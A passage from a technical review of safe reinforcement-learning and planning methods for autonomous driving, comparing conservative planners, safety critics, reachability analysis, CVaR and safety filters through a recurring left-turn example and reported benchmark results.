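The researchers also do not report how often the car completed the turn. DCP stopped the car in the riskiest cases, so some of its runs without a collision may have left it stuck. The researchers acknowledge that planning for the worst case can cause deadlock, but they consider it necessary when no faster policy has guaranteed performance.

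The number of networks controls how cautious DCP is.

| Networks | Runs with a collision (%) | Average speed (m/s) | Speed lost compared with the efficient planner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.57 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.40 | 31 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.21 | 35 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.19 | 36 |

Adding a second network removed about three-quarters of the efficient planner's collisions and reduced its speed by only 8%. Using five networks removed the rest. With no collisions left to prevent, going from five to 20 made the car another 19% slower with no measurable gain in safety. The main comparison uses five networks, the fastest setting without a collision, but this setting was chosen on the same 300 cases, so new cases would be a fairer test.

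### Uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning

DCP compares all its candidates on equal terms. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* instead uses uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), which starts from a baseline policy and departs from it only when the evidence favours another action. The baseline is a rule-based planner that generates seven trajectories, predicts other vehicles' paths with a simple model, discards trajectories that would lead to a collision and picks the best-scoring of the rest. If none is left, it brakes.

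UBRL trains ten critics, and each new record enters each critic's training data with a probability of 0.8. For every action, each critic votes on whether that action is worth more than the baseline's. The action with the most votes replaces the baseline's if it meets three conditions:

- Its average estimate is at least as high as that of the baseline's action.
- Its share of the votes exceeds a set threshold.
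- The critics have trained on both actions often enough in similar states.

The training target for an action is

r + γQ(s′, π_b(s′))

where π_b is the baseline policy. Q(s, a) is therefore the value of departing from the baseline once and then returning to it. The target also avoids the maximum over unfamiliar actions that inflates estimates in ordinary Q-learning.

If the values are exact, this definition gives a real guarantee. Let V_b be the value of following the baseline, Q_b the value of departing from it once, and π a policy that departs only when Q_b is at least as high as V_b. Then

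V_b(s) ≤ Q_b(s, π(s)) = E[r + γV_b(s′)] ≤ E[r + γQ_b(s′, π(s′))]

The last step applies the same rule in the next state. Repeating this step for every later state shows that π is worth at least as much as the baseline.

The target also makes UBRL miss manoeuvres that need several departures from the baseline in a row. Suppose the baseline always waits for the clear gap, even from the edge of the oncoming lane. Creeping forward and then returning to the baseline is worth −0.5 + 8.49 = 7.99, which is less than waiting, so UBRL would never creep forward. Yet creeping forward and then turning when there is room is worth 9.35.

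At the unclear gap, the vote works well if the log contains a collision. With one collision in 100 turns, about eight of the ten critics train on it and estimate the value of turning at about 3.6, while the other two estimate it at 10. Only two vote for turning, and the average estimate is 4.9, so the car waits. If the log contains no collision, all ten vote for turning.

The third condition would not prevent this mistake unless it required more than 100 turns. It is also weaker than it sounds because it counts how often training used an action in a similar state, not the number of separate records. The researchers note that training may use a single record many times.

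#### Results at a T-junction

The researchers tested UBRL on an unprotected left turn at a T-junction in CARLA. They saved versions of the policy throughout training and gave each 1,000 attempts. UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%, and every version did better than the baseline. An ordinary Q-learning policy was worse than the baseline for about the first 120,000 training steps. This is good evidence that the fallback protects the car from a poorly trained policy.

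The guarantee concerns success and does not ensure safety. An attempt fails if the car crashes or stands still for about five seconds, and the reward is 0 in both cases. A policy that crashed in 52 of 1,000 attempts but never got stuck would score 94.8% and count as an improvement over a baseline that never crashed but got stuck in 328, which would score 67.2%. The researchers do not report the two kinds of failure separately.

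They also show how the critics' estimates varied in three selected cases.

| Case | Times trained | Variance of the ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Well sampled | 431 | 0.005 |
| Thinly sampled | 38 | 0.013 |
| Never sampled | 0 | 0.017 |

The variance of the critics' estimates ranked the three cases in the right order, but it was only slightly higher for the case absent from their training data than for the one with few samples. Three examples are also too few to show how reliably variance separates good estimates from bad ones.

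In one recorded drive, the learned policy would have continued across the junction in a situation with no training data, where the variance was 0.028. UBRL instead used the baseline, which braked almost to a stop and avoided a possible collision with a vehicle turning ahead. The learned policy took over again less than half a second later.

### What the guarantees assume

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most public papers on end-to-end driving report better test results, not formal guarantees. By contrast, DCP is meant to guarantee its performance even in cases missing from its training data, and UBRL is meant never to do worse than its baseline. Both guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

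DCP's lower bound is valid only if at least one of its networks gives an estimate at or below the true value. Suppose the true value is one more draw from the distribution that produced the networks' estimates. With n networks, the true value is then equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 values, so it is the lowest, and the bound fails, with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 17% for five networks and 4.8% for 20. A 95% bound would need 19 networks, although five were enough to avoid collisions in the test.

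This calculation applies to one candidate chosen in advance. If ten candidates have independent bounds that each fail 5% of the time, at least one fails about 40% of the time. Choosing the highest bound also favours bounds that are too high, just as choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. A planner can allow for this by using a 99.5% bound for each of the ten. It would then need about 1,790 clean turns at the unclear gap, instead of 1,010, before the lower bound for turning exceeded the true value of waiting.

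Real networks also share errors. If the data do not show that a particular kind of driver speeds up to close a gap, all n networks may fail to predict it. DCP can sometimes detect a collision that never happened in the data, because its networks predict movements and the simulation then checks whether the paths cross. But the networks still have to predict the dangerous movement.

DCP's derivation also assumes that other drivers do not react to the car. It splits the prediction into two independent parts, one for the car and one for everyone else. The network in the experiment receives the candidate action as an input, so it could learn some reactions, but the argument for the lower bound does not cover them.

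Ignoring reactions can make the bound too low or too high. DCP waits longer than necessary when an oncoming driver would have slowed for a creeping car. It underestimates the danger of sudden braking when a driver behind cannot stop in time. Reactions learned in a simulator can also be wrong. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) warns that closed-loop benchmarks can contain an implicit "others always yield" bias. Networks trained on such traffic would all predict that the oncoming car will stop.

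#### When no safe action is left

DCP picks the candidate with the highest lower bound even if all ten bounds are very low, so its caution helps only if one of the candidates is safe. Zhou, Cao and colleagues exclude cases in which every action leads to a collision, and assume that a planner is safe if it avoids everywhere other vehicles could reach. This is reasonable when the car is behind the stop line. But once the car is halfway across the oncoming lane, braking may be the most dangerous candidate, and the ten candidates may not include the swerve or acceleration that would get the car clear.

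*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied vision-language-action models with an imperfect checker that removed every candidate it predicted would break a safety constraint, and counted the decisions at which no candidates were left. There were 268 such decisions with five candidates per decision, 68 with ten, three with 30, and none with 50 or more. The study did not test whether stopping would have been safe when no candidates remained.

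Confidence in a high value doesn't guarantee that the car can avoid a crash either. *HyPlan* (2025) combines a forward search with a learned policy and ends the search early when the learned value and the confidence in it are both high. It acknowledges that, even then, the car can be in a situation where it will crash despite braking continuously from that point on.

The baseline may also perform worst in the situations where it is most needed. For example, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 0 at the accident sites that Hallgarten and colleagues added to nuPlan. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) therefore reverses UBRL's arrangement. PDM-Closed drives by default, and a learned policy takes over when all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. This can free a stuck car, but it means the hardest situations are handled by a policy that,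 according to the paper, tends to overfit to the other drivers in its training.

#### Comparing with the baseline

UBRL also needs a good estimate of the baseline's value. If all ten critics estimate the value of waiting at 4 when it is really 8.49, they will all rate turning higher, even if their estimate of 4.9 for turning is correct. To reduce this risk, UBRL starts training with the baseline's actions and tries others only after the critics' estimates for those actions broadly agree, although the estimates could still share an error.

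Small errors can add up because the car may depart from the baseline at every decision. Suppose each departure is really worth 0.005 less than the baseline's action. With UBRL's discount factor of 0.995, the total loss over 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving, can reach 0.39 on a scale where success is worth 1.

DCP doesn't guarantee that its choice is better than a baseline, because it compares one lower bound with another. To establish an improvement with confidence, a planner should compare the new action's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound. In the left-turn example, ten collisions in 10,000 turns at the clear gap give waiting an upper bound of 8.7. Turning then requires about 1,200 clean turns, compared with 820 when the planner uses the lower bound for waiting.

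A planner can also put a lower bound on the difference directly. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) learns a new policy from one part of the data and uses another part to calculate a lower bound on its improvement over the baseline. It adopts the new policy only if that bound is above zero. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. This is a clearer guarantee than a vote among critics, but it covers only average performance. A new driving policy could pass by improving thousands of ordinary turns while making a rare kind of turn more dangerous.

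### The price of caution

Choosing by a lower bound reduces the average return if most of the avoided actions are safe. Suppose the car meets many kinds of unclear gap and has a separate log of 100 turns for each kind. Turning at a dangerous gap has a 1% collision risk and is worth 4.9, while turning at a harmless gap has a 0.1% risk and is worth 9.49. Waiting is worth 8.49 at every gap.

| Planner | Average loss at a dangerous gap | Average loss at a harmless gap |
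|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Highest lower bound | 0 | 1 |

The planner that uses the highest estimate turns whenever the log contains no collision, which happens for 37% of dangerous gaps and 90% of harmless ones. The planner that uses lower bounds always waits, because 100 logged turns are never enough to justify turning. The lower-bound planner has the higher average return only if at least 41% of the gaps are dangerous. With a collision penalty of 5,000, this threshold falls to about 5%.

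A designer who uses a lower bound therefore treats serious mistakes as worse than the reward makes them. That may be right for a car, but the designer should check whether the collision penalty already reflects that extra caution.

In UBRL's test, the success rate fell as the voting threshold rose above 0.4, because the more cautious car used good learned actions less often. A very strict requirement for past training had a similar effect, although a moderate one helped.

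A cautious car may also never collect the data it needs to become less cautious. If it always waits at the unclear gap, its record stays at 100 turns there and the lower bound stays at −5. Data on more turns has to come from human drivers, a simulator or a car that is allowed to take more risk.

### Confidence-aware learning on real vehicles

The Tsinghua group took this approach furthest in dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning (DCARL), a method for cars that learn from the data they collect while driving. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues aimed to guarantee that further training never makes the car drive worse. They tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and reported that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy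 at every stage without long training beforehand.

The group also demonstrated the system on a vehicle at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. In Xinhua's March 2023 news report *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, team leader Yang Diange said that large-scale tests on open roads were still to come. The vehicle tests show that the method can run and improve on a real car, but they are much weaker evidence about rare collisions.

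Guaranteeing that a planner never gets worse from one update to the next is harder than keeping it above a fixed baseline, because each update has to be at least as good as the one before. If the planner checks each update with 95% confidence and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful update in 20 can reach 64%. A guarantee over a car's lifetime therefore requires a much stricter check of each update.

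#### Human drivers as the fallback

Later systems use human drivers or other experts both as a fallback and as a source of data. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a policy while a person watches and takes over when necessary. The critic learns a value of 1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it replaced. A second policy then learns from ordinary rewards, and the car switches between the two policies according to their predicted distributions of returns. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on real roads.

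They also give an upper limit on the total probability of failure during the supervised phase. In simplified form, leaving out a further term that can only raise it, the limit is

(ε + κ)/(1 − γ)

where ε is the probability that the person chooses an unsafe action, and κ is the probability that the person fails to stop one. With γ = 0.99, a supervisor who misses 1% of unsafe actions already brings the limit to 1, which guarantees nothing. The formula is useful only if the person almost never makes a mistake.

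*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) improves the planner of autonomous buses using disengagements, which are events where automated driving has to be interrupted. On fixed routes, disengagements often cluster in the same places, so they indicate the situations where the planner needs more data. But disengagements are few, and ordinary imitation learning easily overfits to so little data.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, in which an expert takes over during training when a danger score exceeds a limit. The score combines the predicted probability of a safety violation with a measure of uncertainty. The limit falls when the car's recent predictions have been poor, so an unfamiliar road leads to more interventions. After taking over, the expert keeps control for a short time to prevent rapid switching.

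The researchers tested SAGE on 100 held-out scenarios based on Waymo recordings. In versions with deliberately aggressive traffic, SAGE collided 13.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for SAC and 29.0% for an earlier safety-focused method. Its average speed was only 5% lower than SAC's. The expert did not intervene during these tests, so the results show the benefit of SAGE's training as a whole, including what it learned from the expert's takeovers, rather than the benefit of a fallback on the road.

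SAGE's uncertainty measure is flawed because it averages the spread each of its models predicts instead of measuring how far the models' predictions differ. In the earlier left-turn example, SAGE's formula would give 0.5 for the unknown vehicle and 4 for the ordinary car that may yield, so it would rate the familiar situation as more uncertain.

#### Returning to the learned policy

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, correct a learned policy only where it is about to fail and failure can still be avoided. Their method first finds the states from which the original policy would stay safe indefinitely, by removing all unsafe states and, working backward, every state from which the policy would eventually reach one. It then looks outside this safe set for states from which different actions could still return the car to it.

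A second function, G, rates how quickly the car can return. It is 1 in the safe set and 0 in an unsafe state. Everywhere else,

G(s) = β max G(s′)

where the maximum is over the available actions and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the car has started to turn left and the oncoming driver speeds up. If two steps of braking would bring the car back to the safe set and β is 0.9, G is 0.81. If the car can neither stop in time nor clear the lane, G is 0.

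When the car leaves the safe set and G is above zero, the planner adds a learned correction to the original action. Once the car is back in the safe set, the original policy drives unchanged, so the added caution does not affect ordinary driving. In simulations on nuPlan, the correction reduced safety incidents by 48% while largely preserving the original policy's performance.

The guarantee applies only if every disturbance leaves the car in a state from which it can recover. The derivation also assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, which is not true of traffic with unpredictable drivers. In practice, neural networks estimate both the safe set and G. If they classify an unsafe state as safe, the correction stays off and the original policy continues towards a collision.

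## Estimating danger separately from reward

With the rewards in the left-turn example, cutting the collision risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth 4.59 periods of waiting. If the clear gap is one period away, the car waits. If it is five periods away, waiting is worth 9.49 − 5 = 4.49 and turning immediately is worth 4.9, so the car turns into the gap it can't judge. The car takes this risk even though every value in the calculation is exact, because the return combines delay and danger in one number, and enough delay can outweigh any small probability of a collision.

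Discounting makes this worse by shrinking the penalty for later collisions. With ICDP's discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a collision ten seconds away counts as −183 instead of −500. Qu and colleagues also give a practical reason to estimate danger separately. A collision affects the reward at only one step of a predicted drive, so the total depends on how well the reward model handles a rare event. A model that predicts only whether a collision has occurred has a simpler task, and its output stays between 0 and 1.

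A designer could raise the collision penalty, but that also makes the value estimate depend more on how many collisions happen to be in the log. The alternative is to limit the risk directly:

maximise the expected return, subject to P(collision) ≤ ε

A constrained Markov decision process maximizes return while keeping collision risk within a limit. One common training method subtracts λ times the collision risk from the return, and raises λ for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. But the limit applies to the average risk over all situations. A policy that takes a 10% risk at one junction in a hundred, and none at the others, meets a limit of 0.1%. To identify the dangerous junction, the planner needs a risk estimate for each action in each state.

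### Safety critics

A safety critic provides that estimate. Let c be 1 if a step ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The critic then learns

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c + (1 − c)γ_risk Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's next action. With γ_risk = 1, this is the probability of a future collision. The critic has its own discount factor, so a designer can give late collisions full weight without changing how the planner values progress.

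In the left-turn example, Q_risk is 1% for turning at the unclear gap and 0.1% for waiting. With a limit of 0.5%, the planner rules out turning, and the car waits even if the clear gap is five periods away. If the car always recognises a bad gap, creeping forward has a risk of 0.01%, because the car then turns at the clear gap in 10% of cases. Creeping therefore remains a candidate, and the planner can choose it if the ordinary Q-function gives it the highest value.

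Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, describe a planner of this kind from the self-driving company Nuro. It works as follows:

1. An imitation model proposes trajectories. In Nuro's own system, hand-written rules can add backup plans.
2. One critic estimates each trajectory's ordinary return and another its risk.
3. The planner removes every trajectory whose risk exceeds the limit. It rescales the policy's probabilities for the rest so that they add up to 1, and draws one.
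4. If no trajectory is left, a recovery policy takes over. Its training favours low risk and ignores progress.

Collisions are rare even in simulation, and one-step updates would spread their effect to earlier steps slowly. CIMRL therefore computes its training targets over many steps, working backward from the end of each simulated drive.

CIMRL also divides a trajectory's ordinary value by a number that grows with its risk, to avoid an abrupt change of behaviour at the limit. This works only if the ordinary values are positive, because dividing −10 by 2 gives −5, which would make a risky trajectory look better.

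The recovery policy also depends on the scale of the risk. Its training target makes each trajectory's probability proportional to exp(−Q_risk). If Q_risk were the probability of a collision, the policy would choose a trajectory with a risk of 0.1 over one with a risk of 0.5 only 60% of the time. A larger penalty per collision would make it choose the safer one more reliably.

Booher and colleagues tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recorded traffic. They compared it with MTR, the imitation model that proposes CIMRL's trajectories, and with a SAC policy.

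| Planner | Collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Average distance from the recorded path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable trajectory | 41.3 | 14.2 | 29.9 |
| SAC | 18.0 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| CIMRL | 16.8 | 21.7 | 1.6 |

CIMRL collided far less often than MTR, the model that supplied its trajectories, but only slightly less often than SAC, and it left the road more often than MTR. Booher and colleagues attribute the road departures to small errors in heading that accumulate until MTR's proposals lead off the road. Filtering can't fix this when every proposal has the same problem.

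CIMRL was also tested on 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro, with collisions and cases of getting stuck each scaled so that an imitation policy scores 100. When CIMRL chose among imitated trajectories, collisions fell to 82 and cases of getting stuck fell to 55. Adding rule-based backup plans reduced getting stuck to 17, but collisions rose to 88. Some collisions were unavoidable because the traffic did not react to the car. Neither test includes a version without the safety critic, so its effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the training.

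Nuro has since run policies trained with CIMRL on public roads, but the paper gives no collision figures from those drives. In one of the company's videos, Booher and colleagues show the planner creeping forward before crossing a junction where the cross traffic doesn't stop.

Handing control to a recovery policy can also leave a car stuck. Li, Yu and colleagues tested Recovery RL, the general method that CIMRL adapts, on simulated left turns in dense traffic. It reduced collisions and traffic violations to 15.8% of drives, compared with 35.3% for SAC, but the car got stuck in 47.3% of drives, compared with 3.3% for SAC.

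### Carrying the worst margin backward

A safety critic that counts collisions assigns the same cost of 0 to a near miss as to an easy pass. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, instead uses a safety margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. The margin is positive when the car is safe and negative in a collision. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the basic equation, in which the value of a state is the worst margin on the best available course:

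V(s) = min{h(s), max V(s′)}

The maximum is over the car's actions. The equation works backward like the Bellman equation, but it keeps the smallest margin instead of adding up rewards. Suppose turning immediately would give successive margins of 20, 12, −1 and 25 metres, and waiting would give 4 metres throughout. Turning has the higher average, at 14 metres, but the space later on cannot offset the collision. Working backward from the last state after turning gives values of 25, −1, −1 and −1, so turning is worth −1 and waiting is worth 4.

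Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, turned to learning because the cost of exact calculation grows too fast with the number of state variables. But the basic equation doesn't work as a training target. If a car can stay behind the stop line indefinitely with a margin of 4 metres, the equation becomes V = min{4, V}. Any value up to 4 satisfies it, so training may never correct a wrong estimate. Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor:

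V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), max V(s′)}

The only solution for the waiting car is now 4. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that γ can represent the probability that the episode continues, and that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

With a smaller γ, the equation can label a doomed state as safe. Suppose a car has a margin of 20 metres until an unavoidable collision k steps later, when the margin is −1. The discounted value is then

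V = 20 − 21γᵏ

With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, this is positive for any collision at least half a second away. With γ = 0.999, it is positive for any collision at least 4.9 seconds away. Margins usually shrink gradually before a crash, which makes the error smaller, but the sign of V is not reliable unless γ is very close to 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted versions for changing the meaning of the value in this way, and proposes an equation that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

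Capping the margin at 2 metres also helps, because γ = 0.99 then gives the correct sign for collisions up to four seconds away. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) also caps the margin, but does so to let its network ignore obstacles beyond a known distance. The network can then train on small scenes and work in larger ones.

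#### The other driver as an opponent

Other drivers also affect what happens next. In the robust form of reachability, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the car plays a game against the worst possible disturbance d:

V(s) = min{h(s), max_a min_d V(s′)}

At the left turn, d could be the oncoming driver's acceleration. A state is safe only if the car can avoid a collision for every acceleration in the permitted range. If that range includes full acceleration, the car will pass up many gaps that almost any real driver would leave open. If it includes only gentle acceleration, the guarantee does not cover a driver who speeds up sharply.

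Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, apply the idea to sudden swerves on slippery roads. Such a swerve can miss the obstacle and still put the car into a spin. Their measure therefore combines a collision margin h₁ with a stability margin h₂ that depends on the tyres and the car's speed. In their notation, positive values are unsafe, and the combined measure is

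h = (1/κ) log(exp(κh₁) + exp(κh₂))

This is a smooth version of the larger of the two. It always exceeds the true maximum, by at most 0.69/κ, so the smoothing makes the estimate more cautious.

A network learns the resulting safe set from recorded extreme driving. A SAC policy then trains with the network's output as a cost, and an adjustable λ enforces a limit on that cost. Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a real vehicle, the car reached its goal more often than the baselines, steered more smoothly and kept larger margins. This is good evidence that the method can run at the limits of tyre grip. But the hazard was an obstacle, so the tests don't show how the method handles a driver who might or might not yield.

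A learned safe set also lacks the guarantee that an exact one provides. Jang and Xiao point out that the network can err in either direction, so it can mark rare, unsafe arrangements of obstacles as safe. They designed their model so that its remaining errors are on the cautious side.

### Averaging the worst returns

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) keeps the ordinary reward but averages only the worst outcomes. Let Z be the return of an action and F⁻¹(τ) its quantile at τ. For the worst share β,

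CVaR_β(Z) = (1/β) ∫₀^β F⁻¹(τ) dτ

With β = 1, this is the expected return. The choice of β makes a large difference at the left turn.

| Worst share β | Turn immediately | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9 | 8.49 |
| 25% | −10.4 | 7.0 |
| 5% | −92 | −1.2 |
| 1% | −500 | −42 |
| 0.1% | −500 | −501 |

If the clear gap is five periods away, turning has a higher expected return than waiting, 4.9 compared with 4.49. With β = 25%, waiting is worth 3.0 and turning is worth −10.4, so the car waits. But this benefit can be lost if β is very small. In the last row, both averages contain only collisions, so the tenfold difference in collision probability no longer affects them, and the car turns to avoid the penalty for waiting.

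Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their planner for junctions without signals. The planner averages CVaR estimates from five critics that predict quantiles. Lowering β generally reduced violations, but a very low β made ordinary states look so dangerous that the car froze, so they settled on 25%.

In dense left turns, their planner had violations in 15.5% of drives without its safety filter, compared with 28.5% for an ensemble version of SAC. CVaR probably contributed to the lower rate, although the planners may differ in other ways.

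CVaR does not fully separate danger from reward, because delay and discomfort still count towards each return. It also can't make up for missing data. If a log contains 100 turns and no collisions, the worst 5% of its returns average 10, the same as the rest.

### Filters that do not use the critic

The methods described so far depend on a learned estimate of the return or the risk. A filter can instead apply a fixed rule to the action the planner chooses.

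Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It does not promise that the car will never be in an accident, which no car can guarantee when others surround it. The aim is that the car never causes one and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

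d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most.

The formula also gives a rough check for the left turn. The turning car has almost no speed along the oncoming lane, so v_f is approximately zero. Suppose the oncoming car travels at 14 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². Then d is about 14 + 1 + 32 = 47 metres. If the oncoming car is closer than that, its driver may have to brake harder than the rule assumes, so the filter blocks the turn.

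With b = 8 m/s², the distance falls to 31 metres. The rule is transparent, but its result depends on how hard one expects other people to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set such values.

#### Barriers that tighten with uncertainty

A control barrier function limits how fast a safety margin can shrink. If h is the margin and λ is between 0 and 1, the condition for each step is

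h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)h(now)

A margin that starts positive can then never become negative. Suppose the car creeps towards the oncoming lane with λ = 0.1 and ten decisions a second. At 2 metres from the lane, it may move at most 0.2 metres per step, or 2 m/s. At 1 metre, the limit is 1 m/s. If the planner's action would exceed the limit, the filter selects the closest permitted action.

Li, Yu and colleagues use barriers based on the distances to other vehicles and the road edge. Acceleration changes these distances only indirectly, through speed, so their barriers also limit how quickly the car approaches. They adjust the condition with two extra terms:

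h(next) + w + δ(σ) ≥ (1 − λ)h(now)

Here h(next) comes from a simple motion model, and w is a learned correction for that model's errors. The term δ depends on σ, the critics' total uncertainty. It relaxes the barrier when σ is below its 95th percentile and tightens it above that, more steeply from the 97.5th percentile on.

They tested this on left turns in denser traffic than in training. The framework has two versions with different barrier formulas. The table shows the version with fewer violations and its fixed-barrier counterpart.

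| Planner | Successful (%) | Stuck (%) | Collision or violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.3 | 3.3 | 35.3 |
| Recovery RL | 36.9 | 47.3 | 15.8 |
| Framework without a barrier | 83.3 | 1.2 | 15.5 |
| Framework with a fixed barrier | 8.5 | 88.1 | 3.4 |
| Framework with an adjusted barrier | 86.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

With the adjusted barrier, the car committed half as many violations as it did without a barrier, and it got stuck in only a few more drives. The fixed barrier had the fewest violations because the car hardly moved. It also limited the car during training, so the policy may have had too little experience to learn how to get through.

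Relaxing the barrier gives up the formal guarantee in most decisions, and the success rate does not reflect this loss. When the margin is zero, an ordinary barrier forbids any further decrease, but a positive δ permits one. The framework then relies on the critics being right when they agree. The barriers also assume that other vehicles keep their current velocity over the short period ahead, which is false when a driver is closing a gap.

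#### Computing the collision check

*DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network has to learn where the road and other vehicles are, but that checking a planned path for collisions requires only geometry.

The system uses a front camera to predict maps of the drivable area and of the space that vehicles will occupy over the next few seconds. It simulates how the car would follow a trajectory and checks the car's four corners and centre against the maps at each position. It counts the positions at which any of these points is off the road or inside another vehicle, and records the smallest clearance. For a left turn, it would reject a path that puts a corner of the car where the oncoming vehicle is predicted to be two seconds later.

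If a trajectory fails the test or has a clearance of 0.4 metres or less, the planner generates a second one. It switches to the second if it has fewer violations, or the same number of violations and at least 0.4 metres more clearance.

Yu and colleagues compared this check with learned alternatives on 12,146 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark scored out of 100. With the same candidate trajectories, the geometric check raised the score by 0.30 points and the best two learned checks raised it by 0.26 and 0.23. They also trained a network on the same predicted maps with 66,385 labelled examples, and its score differed from the geometric check's by 0.01 points, well within the margin of error. Learning the check had no measurable benefit for these two rules.

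The geometric check still misses many failures. In an audit of scenes where the original planner had failed, it found 79% of the collisions and 63% of the departures from the road, even with the true maps instead of predicted ones. One reason for the misses is its coarse grid, with cells 0.4 metres wide. Its five points can also miss a narrow object beside the car.

On the original planner, the check fixed a serious failure in 53 scenes and introduced a new one in 9 scenes. Yu and colleagues got a larger benefit by using the check during training, with the true maps, to teach the planner which of its own trajectories were safer. This added 0.92 points. After this training, also running the check at decision time brought no measurable gain with predicted maps but a small gain with the true maps, so errors in the predicted maps were the main remaining weakness.

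### SAFER

SAFER combines several of these ideas in one planner. It estimates collision risk separately, but uses the estimate as a penalty rather than a limit.

SAFER learns from failures staged in the CARLA simulator. Qu and colleagues used an existing reinforcement-learning driver as the expert, along with 13 less trained versions of a similar driver. They added random noise to some of the driving and scripted late braking only where the expert could still stop in time. The expert labelled every state with the correct action and the value it expected. The data contain 22 million steps and 30,566 collisions.

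From these data, a network learns to predict the next 1.6 seconds for any sequence of actions. It sees a bird's-eye view built from the exact positions of all road users, which a real car doesn't have. For each predicted step k, it estimates the reward r_k, the probability S_k that the drive is still going on, and the probability p_k that a collision has happened by then. It also estimates the value V of the final state. The planner scores each sequence by

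J = Σ γᵏS_k r_k + γᴴS_H V − 50p̄

where H is 16 steps and p̄ is the average of p_k over those steps. An early collision counts for more, because it affects every later p_k.

Suppose the predicted return is 40 for turning and 35 for waiting. If the collision probability for turning is 0 for eight steps and 0.4 for the other eight, p̄ is 0.2 and the penalty is 10. Turning then scores 30, so the car waits. But a 1% collision probability lowers the score by at most 0.5 points, about 1% of the return of a good sequence. The total reduction is somewhat larger because the return also includes the reward's own collision penalty. SAFER can still favor a slightly riskier sequence that makes more progress, just as an ordinary Q-function can.

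The planner scores 135 action sequences, then scores another 135 close to the best 16. It carries out the first action of a weighted average of the best sequences. Averaging reduces jerky driving, but at a left turn, the average of a sequence that accelerates through a gap in traffic and one that stops at the line may stop the car halfway across.

#### The braking constraint

To stop the risk estimate from treating hard braking as a cause of danger, the training program makes a copy of each recorded action sequence with harder braking and predicts its risk. It then adds the loss

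max(0, p(harder braking) − p(recorded))

averaged over the steps. The loss is zero if harder braking lowers the risk estimate or leaves it unchanged. The simulated data support this in most cases. Where the expert would brake for a hazard, collisions within 1.6 seconds were about half as frequent when the driver did brake.

The rule is wrong when another car is following too closely to stop. Qu and colleagues had this problem in MetaDrive, a second simulator, where the other vehicles replay recorded movements and don't react. Braking could cause a rear-end collision, so they switched the constraint off while the planner was learning from its own driving. They did not test a version of SAFER trained without the constraint from the start, so the constraint's contribution to safety is unknown.

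#### Results in CARLA

Each version drove 76 routes three times. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The table gives collisions per 100 km.

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Drives that got stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
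| Imitation of the expert | 0.65 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| Planning without the risk penalty | 0.62 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0 |
| With the risk penalty | 0.70 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8 |
| With further learning while driving | 0.77 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| With extra pedestrian data | 0.80 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0 |

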